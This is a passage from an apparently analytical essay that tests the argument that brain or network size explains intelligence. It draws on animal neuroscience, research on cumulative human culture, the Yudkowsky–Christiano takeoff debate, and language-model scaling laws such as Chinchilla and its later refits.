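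The number of forebrain neurons might explain these results, except that parrots do badly. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* gives their average success rate as 45%, compared with 96% for the crow family, although the two groups have similar brain sizes and neuron densities. The cylinder task may be a poor measure of self-control, but then the ravens' success on it is not strong evidence either. Gorillas also did worse on this task than chimpanzees, although they have more cortical neurons, an estimated 8 to 9 billion.

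*Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* warns that researchers have often tested each bird species on its own speciality, such as tool use in New Caledonian crows or food hiding in jays. A bird may excel at its speciality without having a general ability to solve new problems.

### Do neuron counts predict intelligence?

A dispute about dinosaurs turned into a wider argument over this question. In 2023 Herculano-Houzel estimated the number of forebrain neurons in *Tyrannosaurus rex* and proposed that such animals shared key cognitive features with monkeys and apes. Critics rejected this, a second group disputed their criticism, and in December 2025 the first critics replied in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues, 2025). They accept that neuron counts correlate with some cognitive abilities but consider the correlation too noisy to infer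 behaviour from. They also withdraw their earlier argument that whales have more cortical neurons than humans without being cleverer, because of the new minke whale count.

Caspar and colleagues point out that direct evidence linking forebrain neuron counts to cognition is scarce, a problem that matters beyond dinosaurs. Their opponents had cited 16 papers for a close link, but none analysed neuron counts directly. Caspar and colleagues know of only one study that used properly measured counts and allowed for similarities between related species. In that study, both absolute and relative measures predicted how often birds invented new ways of feeding in the wild.

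Second, body size alone accounts for about 80% of the variation in forebrain neuron number among mammals, and about 90% among primates. This makes it hard to distinguish a correlation between neuron number and ability from one between body size and ability.

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, on the other hand, call the number of neurons in the pallium the strongest anatomical correlate of cognitive capacity found so far in vertebrates. The two views are less opposed than they seem, since the best available predictor can still be a poor one. The argument for superintelligence from brain size requires that adding neurons reliably adds ability, which is a much stronger claim than a correlation. Caspar and colleagues find it implausible that abilities are "unlocked" simply by adding unspecified forebrain neurons.

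### Differences within a species

Comparing members of the same species removes most differences in brain design. In humans, brain volume and intelligence test scores have a correlation of about 0.2, according to a combined analysis of many studies by Pietschnig and colleagues (2015, later updated) and a large brain-scan study by Nave and colleagues (2019). Brain volume therefore statistically accounts for about 4% of the variation in scores, which is the square of the correlation. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average would score about three points higher on average. If we picked two people at random, the one with the larger brain would have the higher score about 56% of the time.

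Even this small relationship may not be causal, because genes or childhood nutrition could affect both brain volume and scores. But healthy adults' brains differ little in size, so the correlation, like the comparisons among insects, is weak evidence about what a much larger difference would do.

Breeding experiments can test causation more directly. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* describes guppies that researchers bred for large or small brains over five generations. Females from the large-brained lines had brains about 15% heavier, with about 12% more neurons at a similar density. In earlier experiments, large-brained guppies did better at learning about numbers, finding their way through a maze, reversing a learned rule, telling potential mates apart and avoiding predators. Their eyesight was no sharper, so better vision does not explain the advantage.

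Breeding fish for brain size has provided the most direct evidence that enlarging a brain can improve cognition, though the breeding may have changed other things about the fish as well. The result also may not generalise, because Caspar and colleagues report that a study of laboratory mice found no link between neuron number and performance. They describe the evidence from indirect measures of neuron number in humans as moderate and markedly different for men and women.

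### The costs of a larger brain

Extra neurons may sometimes be useful, but they need a lot of energy, which is one reason evolution has not produced enormous brains more often. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* (Judaš, Sedmak and Kostović, 2013) cites an estimate of 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, based on six species of rodents and primates. By that estimate, a human brain needs about 520 kilocalories a day, and one with twice as many neurons would need over 1,000. Humans already use 20–25% of their resting energy on the brain, compared with about 8% for monkeys and apes and 3–4% for most mammals. Judaš and colleagues think our ancestors probably had to invent cooking, which makes food quicker to eat and increases the energy it yields, before they could feed a brain like ours.

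Almost all of that energy becomes heat. A brain twice as wide has eight times the volume but only four times the surface, so it depends more on blood flow to stay cool.

Neurons also become harder to connect as a brain grows. If every neuron had a direct link to every other, 1,000 neurons would need 499,500 links and 100,000 neurons would need about five billion. A hundredfold increase in neurons would require about ten thousand times as many links. Real neurons connect to only a small fraction of the others, but if that fraction stayed constant as the brain grew, the number of links would increase just as steeply.

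Larger brains limit the number of connections they need by linking each neuron to a smaller fraction of the others and dividing neurons into modules, with many connections inside each module and few between them. Splitting 1,000 fully connected neurons into ten fully connected groups of 100 cuts the number of links from 499,500 to 49,500, plus whatever the groups need to communicate. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi, quoted in Scientific American, argues that the many specialised areas of a large brain are mostly a way of coping with this connection problem, not a sign that the animal is smarter. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity*, however, suggests that the reorganisation may be one reason why species with larger brains do better on some tests of self-control and general cognition.

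Signals also have further to travel in a larger brain. They move along axons, the long fibres that connect neurons, and thicker axons are faster. But according to Scientific American, doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and increases its speed by only about 40%, so speed rises with the square root of width. By that rule, a brain twice as wide would need axons four times as thick to keep its crossing times the same. Each axon would be twice as long with 16 times the cross-section, and so take up 32 times the space in a brain with only eight times the volume. As real brains get larger, their axons thicken too little to prevent longer delays, and wiring still takes up a growing share of the brain.

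Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, but neurons can't shrink indefinitely. An axon fires when enough tiny pores in its membrane open, and heat sometimes opens pores at random. In an axon thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres, a single random opening can set off a false signal. The thinnest axons in the human cortex are already close to this limit.

### What "complexity" has to mean

Someone who believes that size, complexity and experience explain human intelligence could say that elephant brains are large enough but not complex enough. For this to be more than true by definition, researchers must be able to measure complexity without already knowing how clever the animal is.

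Several obvious measures of the brain fail to explain differences in intelligence. The elephant's cortex is more folded than a human's. Larger brains have more specialised areas, but cows have far more neurons than mice and are not noticeably smarter. The general layout of the network is not distinctive to humans either. *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* studied the wiring of the pigeon brain, and *Dopamine modulation of learning and memory in the prefrontal cortex* describes such bird networks as very similar to those of mammals, with modules linked through a core of highly connected hubs. If pigeons and people share this layout, it cannot by itself explain the difference in their intelligence.

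More promising measures are how many of a brain's neurons can contribute to flexible behaviour and how many steps a signal needs to get from one region to another. Scientific American describes a brain-imaging study in which people with shorter paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQs, and another, of 29 people, in which those with the most direct and fastest communication between areas had the best working memory. These are correlations, and the second sample is small, but researchers can at least measure the connections between brain areas separately from intelligence.

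Both measures depend on a brain's design, and Willemet argues that the brains of different groups of mammals are not scaled versions of a single model, so we can infer little from the size of an elephant's brain about its abilities compared with ours. Comparisons within one design are more informative, and they give the argument from size more support. Judaš and colleagues describe the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain, with about the number of neurons that the primate pattern predicts. Perhaps our ancestors had a good design and evolution enlarged it. But ours is the largest brain of any living primate, so we can't observe in any animal what enlarging that design further would do.

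### Which costs a machine escapes

A machine does not have to fit through a birth canal or forage for food. Its signals are also much faster. Light in a glass fibre travels about 300 kilometres in the time the fastest axons take to carry a pulse 15 centimetres. A machine can therefore be far larger than a brain before its delays become comparable, though delays between distant data centres still matter. Noise affects transistors too, since a few misplaced atoms can make a very small one unreliable, but engineers can add circuits that detect and correct errors.

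Machines do have the other disadvantages of size. Their chips use energy and give off heat, and the number of possible connections between processors, as between neurons, grows with the square of their number. Designers of large computers therefore also group parts that communicate often and limit the traffic between groups. Unlike evolution, they can discard a design that scales badly and start again.

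These differences make elephants and whales a poor guide to how well machines will scale, but they also weaken the original argument. A defender who dismisses the elephant because machines are built differently from animals cannot then rely on the comparison between ants and humans, since they are animals too.

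## How much of human ability comes from shared experience?

Humans and chimpanzees have brains of much the same design, so we can learn more about the effect of size by comparing them than by comparing humans with ants or elephants. A human brain weighs about three times as much as a chimpanzee's and has about two and a half times as many neurons in its cortex. The two species differ far more in their technology. Chimpanzees crack nuts with stones and fish for termites with sticks, while humans have cities, antibiotics and spacecraft.

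The timing also fits poorly with an explanation based on brain size. Human brains reached roughly their present size more than 200,000 years ago, but farming is only about 12,000 years old and writing about 5,000. Hamilton (2025), in *Scaling the human niche*, puts the average American's energy use in 2014 at 9,500 watts, over a hundred times what a human body uses at rest. People in industrial countries burn about as much energy in their bodies as hunter-gatherers do, so almost all of the increase comes from technology.

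An improvement in the brain without a change in size might explain the delay, but it does not fit the archaeological record well. According to *The acheulean handaxe*, many signs of modern behaviour appeared at several African sites by 70,000 to 90,000 years ago, disappeared between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago, and later returned. Although a genetic change could explain their first appearance, it would not explain why they disappeared.

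The obvious alternative is that people learn from one another. Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain* describes anthropologist Charles Perreault's attempt to measure how much this helped. He compared the ranges of nearly 6,000 mammal species with the age and diversity of their lineages. He estimated that typical mammals would have needed about 88 million years, and would have split into some 2,200 species, to spread as widely as humans did in under 300,000 years. This shows that something other than genetic adaptation explains most of the human spread, but it doesn't identify the cause. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution, points out that cooperation, language, individual intellect or some combination of them could also explain it.

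### Comparing young children with apes

If larger brains make humans better at thinking in general, young children should outperform apes by a similar margin at everything. If humans instead have a special talent for learning from others, children at some age should be ahead of apes in social skills but not in reasoning about objects. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested these predictions by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German two-and-a-half-year-olds, who had been talking for about a year.

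| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Tracking a hidden reward as it changes location | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Finding a hidden reward by the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone do it | 86% | 10% | 7% |
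| Following someone's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The children and chimpanzees had the same average on the ten physical tasks, but children did significantly better on four and chimpanzees on three. The children's successes included tasks that required working out a cause before acting, such as finding the reward when only one container rattled. Herrmann and colleagues therefore acknowledge that humans may specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

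The children's lead on the social tasks depends heavily on one task, copying a demonstrated solution, which had only three trials but makes up a third of the social average. Without it, the gap between children and chimpanzees shrinks from 38 percentage points to about 20, which is still large. Children did better on five of the six social tasks.

A human ran all the tests, which may have favoured the children. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with these social tasks found no sign that apes do better with their own species, and that the apes were bolder than the children around new people and objects.

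The children's age matters more. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the experiment compared toddlers with apes that were mostly much more mature. It shows that humans have an early talent for social learning, but not that a human adult who grew up without culture would be no better than a chimpanzee at physical reasoning. An experiment that could settle this would be unethical.

The test battery may also be too coarse to detect the effects of brain size. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave it to 18 macaques and baboons. Their results were largely comparable to those of the apes, although a baboon's brain is only about a third the size of a chimpanzee's. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for birds with far smaller brains. Brain size may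 hardly affect these skills, or the tasks may be too easy to separate good reasoners from very good ones.

### How knowledge accumulates

Learning from others becomes powerful when each generation can improve on what it inherits. Derex (2026), in *Cumulative Culture*, defines cumulative culture as the improvement of cultural traits over time as innovations build up across individuals and generations. Researchers compare it to a ratchet, which turns only forwards, because people tend to keep a useful invention once it has spread. The results go beyond what anyone could invent alone. For example, nobody could rediscover the metallurgy, chemistry and electronics behind a smartphone in one lifetime.

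The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is the best-known proponent of the idea that a society works as a "collective brain", which he and Muthukrishna develop in *Innovation in the collective brain* (2016). *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* explains that an innovation does not require a particular innovator, just as a thought does not require a particular neuron. On this view, most large advances come from luck and from combining existing ideas.

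People can improve a technology without understanding it. If hunters copy whoever brings home the most meat, good bow designs will spread even if nobody knows why they work. Derex reports experimental support for this, but notes that researchers still disagree about how much causal reasoning contributes.

Knowledge can also disappear. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), defend a model of this that Henrich published in 2004. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous one. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α, but some copies are better than others, and β measures how much they vary. With N people in the group, average skill changes in each generation by

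Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

where ε is a constant of about 0.58 and ln N is the natural logarithm of N. The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from having an unusually skilled person to copy, who is likely to be further above average in a larger group.

Setting the change to zero gives the smallest group that can maintain a skill. If α is five times β, about 83 people are enough, but if it is eight times β, the group needs about 1,700. Small groups should therefore lose their most difficult skills first.

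The logarithm also implies steeply diminishing returns to group size. Each doubling of the group adds the same amount to the rate of improvement, whether it adds a hundred people or a million. Increasing the group from a thousand people to a million does not quite double the second term.

### Do larger groups have better tools?

Derex and colleagues tested this prediction in 2013 with a computer game, described in Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. They divided 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and showed them how to draw a simple arrowhead, which earned little, and a harder fishing net, which earned more. In each of 15 rounds, each player drew one of the tools, received a score, and saw their teammates' designs and scores.

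Most players' first tools were worse than those in the demonstration. By the end, players in groups of 8 and 16 were making tools at least as good as the demonstrated ones. Small groups were much more likely to switch to the arrowhead and permanently lose the ability to make the net. But the groups of 16 did about as well as the groups of 8, so the benefit of size may level off quickly.

Even this result is in dispute. Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the same data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and concluded that larger groups did worse. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports another experiment, in which people made paper planes after seeing those of one, two or four predecessors. Of these three groups, only those who saw one predecessor's plane improved their flight distance over successive generations, and people working alone improved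 about as much. People who saw more planes may have had too much to remember, and so copied less selectively. Henrich and colleagues, however, cite experiments with knots, jigsaw puzzles and virtual totem poles in which larger groups developed better skills.

Outside the laboratory, islands offer a natural test because their populations are fairly separate. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing equipment of ten Pacific island groups at the time of early European contact. As the science writer Matt Ridley explains, they measured complexity by counting working parts. A stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever counted as 16. Larger populations had more varied and more complex equipment.

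Ten groups are a small sample, but a later study, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found a similar pattern in 40 small-scale food-producing societies. Population size statistically accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the total number of parts. The risk of food shortages, a rival explanation, did not account for the relationship.

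### The case against population size

The most thorough criticism comes from Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They identified eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause, such as environmental risk or how often people move camp. Only two found the predicted effect, one of them Kline and Boyd's. Neither accounted for specialisation, although a larger society can support full-time blacksmiths and carpenters who get better through practice.

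Vaesen and colleagues also reject the example that inspired Henrich's model. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia about 12,000 to 10,000 years ago, and Henrich argued that the isolated population was too small to maintain its complex tools. According to Vaesen and colleagues, the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making are bone points, which are easy to produce by breaking a bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians continued to make seaworthy bark canoes, woven baskets and waterproof shelters, all of which are harder to make.

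Another criticism concerns who copies whom. Studies of small-scale societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents, and if everyone did only that, a larger population would have no advantage in the model. Henrich and colleagues reply that people often learn from their parents first and later copy someone more successful. Among the Aka of central Africa, for example, young men learn to hunt elephants from great hunters. If people copy the best model only a fraction p of the time, the equation becomes

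Δz = p[−α + β(ε + ln N)]

A small p slows the change but does not reverse its direction or alter the critical population size.

Henrich and colleagues also argue that many of the negative studies measured the wrong population. A band of 50 that regularly meets its neighbours may share knowledge with a thousand others, so the size of the band or language group is a poor measure of how many people its members can learn from. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a defender can always blame a negative result on unmeasured contacts.

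The evidence that population size affects the complexity of tool kits is therefore mixed, and *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* notes that the effect may be stronger for food-producing societies than for hunter-gatherers. But even if population size had no effect on tool kits, people would still inherit most of what they know.

### Two readings of human evolution

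The difference between chimpanzees and humans also features in debates about how quickly AI might improve. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argued that modest changes to brains brought large gains in intelligence. By his figures, brains grew only about fourfold over roughly five million years of human evolution. They evidently did not need to grow a hundredfold, which counts against the idea that each step up in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware. There is also no sign that each improvement took ten times as long as the one before.

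Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If further thinking brought little benefit, the brain should shrink and the body should use the saved energy elsewhere. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so better wiring must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. Similarly, cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting, because they install so much more of it.

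This gives some support to the premise that more size and complexity bring more ability, but much less to the idea that size explains the human advantage. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information. He argues that if enlarging an early ancestor's brain had been enough, evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner, since organs can change size quickly. He called it "entirely pointless" to predict AI from growth in computing power alone, though he was writing before large language models.

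Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued instead in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that the jump from chimpanzees to humans is a poor guide to AI. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, design technology or accumulate culture, so small changes could have produced huge gains in these abilities. The difference between chimpanzees and humans is much smaller at the things chimpanzees evolved to do. AI developers, by contrast, deliberately try to make their systems useful, so they should find the easy improvements early and progress should be more gradual.

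Herrmann and colleagues' results fit Christiano's account fairly well, since the children's largest lead was in learning from others and they had no overall lead in handling the physical world. But developers may also be largely neglecting an ability as valuable to machines as culture was to our ancestors, in which case a small change to current training methods could still produce a sudden jump.

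Christiano's argument also concerns how abrupt progress will be, not how far it can go. Gradual improvement could still take machines well beyond humans.

Yudkowsky considers a more serious difficulty. The ability to accumulate knowledge may be a threshold that a species crosses only once. If so, much of the gap between chimpanzees and humans came from crossing it, and later improvements to the brain would not bring another gain of that size. But humans may be only slightly past it. People cannot transfer a complete skill directly to another mind, as machines perhaps could, and the invention of printing suggests that better ways of sharing knowledge can still bring large gains. Yudkowsky does not settle the question, and it probably cannot be settled from the human record alone.

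### What culture means for the argument

Culture weakens the claim that individual brain size explains human power. Citing spacecraft to show what a human brain can do that an ant's can't credits one brain with the work of millions of people over thousands of years. Comparing people today with people 50,000 years ago makes the role of culture even clearer, because their brains were about the same size and almost all the difference in their technology came from accumulated knowledge.

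The same evidence strengthens the claim that experience matters, if "experience" includes what people pass on to each other. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills.

But experience is not enough without a brain that can use it. The apes in the study had grown up in close contact with humans, but still solved the demonstrated problem no more than one time in ten. Yudkowsky makes a similar point by imagining chimpanzees that can transfer skills directly between their brains. They would probably never understand linear algebra, even after a million years.

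Developers train language models on text that people have written over centuries, so the models learn much of what people have recorded without having to rediscover it. This is a better reason to expect powerful machines than a comparison of neuron counts. However, a system that learned everything humans know would still have to make its own discoveries to get much further.

A larger network does not necessarily accumulate knowledge faster. Derex and Mesoudi argue in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures* that the structure of a population, which limits who learns from whom, can itself promote innovation. Partly separate groups can try different approaches, whereas a fully connected group may settle on one idea too early. In *What makes us smart*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) also emphasise institutions such as courts and science, which help groups process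 information and make better decisions. A network of machines would need some equivalent of these institutions, because sharing everything also spreads mistakes.

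## What has making artificial networks larger achieved?

Engineers can make an artificial network a hundred times larger while leaving almost everything else about it unchanged, which nobody can do with a chimpanzee. For machines, at least, such experiments are a much more direct test of whether size and experience bring ability than comparisons between species are.

### Parameters and synapses

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, and the largest model of the same type two years later had 530 billion. The human brain has about 150 trillion synapses, nearly 300 times the larger model's parameter count. Companies now rarely disclose the size of their best models, so outsiders can't make the same comparison for 2026.

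Parameters and synapses are only loosely comparable anyway. A parameter is a single number that stays fixed once training ends, whereas a synapse's effect on the next neuron rises and fades over several milliseconds, sometimes fails to occur, and changes with recent activity. But synapses seem to store their strength rather coarsely. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, cites estimates from a quarter of a bit to about five bits per synapse, while computers commonly use 16 or 32 bits for a number. Synapses are also idle most of the time. Carlsmith estimates that an average synapse receives between one signal a second and one every ten seconds, while GPT-3 uses essentially all its parameters for every token.

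Carlsmith, a philosopher, estimated how much computing power would be enough to do what a brain does. The simplest calculation multiplies the number of synapses (100 trillion to 1,000 trillion) by the number of signals each receives per second (0.1 to 1) and allows one arithmetic operation per signal. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ operations per second. After considering learning and other complications, Carlsmith found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough.

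The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second in 2020, some 400 times that best guess, yet nobody could make it think like a person. This does not refute the estimate, because Carlsmith assumed that the computer had the right software, which may be very hard to create. Even the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, has been hard to simulate. Biologists have had a map of the neurons' connections since 1986, and computers were powerful enough, but when Carlsmith wrote, no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

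Carlsmith also doubts that a single number could be "equivalent" to a brain. We can estimate how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge across the same river as a steel one, but it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is equal to.

Training a model takes far more compute than running it once. Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters from the AI company DeepMind, took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a brain would need 18 years to perform as many. Across Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's speed, the time runs from two months to 1,800 years. Gopher's abilities didn't match those of a human of any age. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports that on a multiple-choice exam, Gopher got 75% of the high-school world history questions right but did no better than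 guessing on high-school mathematics.

### How error falls as networks grow

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token of a text. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one would have a loss of zero.

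In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured how this loss depends on network size, data and compute. They trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law, which means that multiplying a resource by a given factor always multiplied the loss by the same fraction, as long as the other resources were plentiful. Doubling the number of parameters reduced the loss by about 5%, whether the model started small or large.

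The shape of the network hardly mattered. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a much narrower one with 48 layers. In brains, by contrast, wiring seems to explain much of what size does not. But Kaplan and colleagues varied one successful design, the Transformer, which almost all language models now use. Their result shows that engineers can scale up a good design without worrying much about its proportions, but it doesn't show that any large network would work well.

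Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times as much compute to make their models 5.5 times larger but train them on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice and trained most of the largest models of the next two years on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, found that this was a mistake. Training programs usually make smaller and smaller changes to the weights towards the end of a run, which improves the final result. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for these changes in every model, and estimated the results of shorter runs from the loss partway through longer ones. The shorter runs would have done better with schedules matched to their length, and the error made extra text look less valuable than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, matching the schedule to the length of each run, and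 concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate.

They then tested the conclusion by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and over four times as much text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the exam, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. On a separate collection of 62 tasks called BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1%, compared with 54.4%. The two models' training differed in other small ways, but Chinchilla also beat a model more than seven times its size on most of the tasks both took.

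So even among artificial networks, the larger one is not always more capable. Developers now often train models that are smaller still. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a company that expects millions of users also has to pay to run the model. It may prefer a smaller model, which costs less to run, and train it on far more text than the ratio recommends.

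### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can fully predict what people will write next. A and B set how much loss comes from limited size and limited data, and the exponents a and b set how quickly those losses shrink as N and D grow. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The last two terms make up the reducible loss, which better training could remove.

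For Chinchilla, the size term is 406.4 divided by 70 billion to the power of 0.34, or 0.083. The data term is 410.7 divided by 1.4 trillion to the power of 0.28, or 0.163. The two terms add up to a reducible loss of about 0.247, which makes the total loss about 1.94.

Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND, so a model with 100 times as many parameters, trained on 100 times as much text, would need 10,000 times the compute.

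| Change to Chinchilla | Compute | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 |
| 100× parameters | 100× | 0.017 | 0.163 | 0.181 |
| 100× tokens | 100× | 0.083 | 0.045 | 0.128 |
| 100× both | 10,000× | 0.017 | 0.045 | 0.062 |

Multiplying both by 100 cuts the reducible loss to about a quarter. The average (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the right token rises from 14.4% to 17.3%. A perfect predictor would reach 18.5%.

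Increasing size alone is much less effective. With 100 times the parameters and the same text, the reducible loss falls by only about a quarter, and by this formula even an infinitely large model would have two-thirds of Chinchilla's reducible loss. The second premise of the original argument is therefore right to include experience as well as size. But increasing the text 100-fold too would take 140 trillion tokens, which may be more good text than people have ever written.

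### What later work changed

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate the formula using data for 240 of the models, which they recovered from a published chart. The original constants fit those data poorly because the program that fitted the formula had stopped too early and because Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which made the data term about 13% too large for a typical dataset. Besiroglu and colleagues got a better fit with E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. With these constants, the reducible loss in the worked example falls about fivefold, from 0.157 to 0.030, instead of fourfold.

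The refit also removed a contradiction. The original formula recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues had chosen 20 for Chinchilla based on their other methods. The corrected formula gives about 20. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the published parameter counts differed by up to 15.2% from those a standard formula gives, but the recommended ratio hardly changed when they used different counts.

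A more serious criticism is that the equation adds separate terms for size and data, so the benefit of extra parameters does not depend on how much text the model has seen. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that the two interact, and that increasing both together helps more than the separate terms imply. Adding one more exponent to the formula reduced its average error on the paper's largest test runs from 5.2% to 0.7%, though on another set of models the error fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%. At the scale of today's largest models, the best ratio of tokens to parameters can differ a hundredfold between the old and new formulas. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes the original formula as having no theoretical basis and recommends fitting the data with a neural network instead.

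These corrections make little difference within the measured range but a large one when extrapolating. The largest model that Hoffmann and colleagues used to fit the formula had about 16 billion parameters, while the one in the worked example would have 7 trillion. The original constants predict a loss of 1.75 for that larger model, but the refit implies that no model can get below 1.82. Small errors also matter more near the minimum loss. An error of 2% in the predicted loss would be 0.035, more than half of the 0.062 by which the loss could still fall under the original formula.

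### The Scaling Paradox

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that scaling laws show small returns from larger models, although these laws are often cited as the reason to expect large ones. In Kaplan and colleagues' results, the loss is inversely proportional to the 0.050 power of compute. Halving the loss therefore requires doubling the compute 20 times, about a millionfold increase. Halving it again would require another millionfold increase. Ord points out that computer scientists would normally call a problem intractable if the resources needed to solve it grew this steeply.

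How bad this is depends on what counts as error. Kaplan and colleagues' formula has no E, so Ord's calculation assumes that a better model could remove all the loss. But if a stranger writes "my sister's name is", nobody can be sure what comes next, and it seems unfair to count that uncertainty against the model. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, halving Chinchilla's total loss is impossible with any amount of compute, while halving its reducible loss takes only about 100 times the compute. The returns still diminish steeply, but a large company can plan for a hundredfold increase.

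A small drop in loss can also bring a large gain in ability. By the same formula, Chinchilla's loss should be only about 3% lower than Gopher's, but its scores were 8 percentage points higher on the exam and 11 points higher on BIG-bench. One reason is that loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy or unimportant. In a long calculation, whether the answer is right may depend on a single token, and learning to predict such tokens hardly changes the average.

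Compute has also grown exponentially. Ord puts the growth in training compute at about fourfold a year. At that rate, compute would increase 10,000-fold, as in the worked example, in less than seven years and a million-fold in ten. Genewein and colleagues put the growth in effective compute at tenfold a year, which would shorten those times to four and six years. If resources keep growing exponentially, even a method with terrible returns can improve steadily.

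Ord accepts much of this. He describes AI progress as impressive over time but poor per unit of resources, and he allows that economic benefits may grow much faster than technical scores. For example, a system that is slightly better than its rivals at finding drugs might be worth far more than they are. The disagreement is then mainly about how long companies can afford the cost.

GPT-4.5, which is sometimes presented as evidence that scaling has already reached its limit, was a smaller step up in compute than GPT-3 or GPT-4. It used ten times the compute of GPT-4, whereas GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each used about 70 times as much as the model before. On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold increase is only a little over half as large, so a smaller improvement was to be expected. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Ord cites press reports that OpenAI was disappointed with GPT-4.5 and notes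 that the company announced plans to retire it soon after its release. He suspects that the returns had worsened even allowing for the smaller step, but acknowledges that this is difficult to measure.

### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

The loss falls smoothly as models grow, but particular abilities often seem to appear all at once. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, small versions of GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers, but performance rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases.

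If this is right, it helps the argument from size. A network much larger than today's might have abilities that no current model shows even weakly, much as an enlarged ape brain might have turned out to support language.

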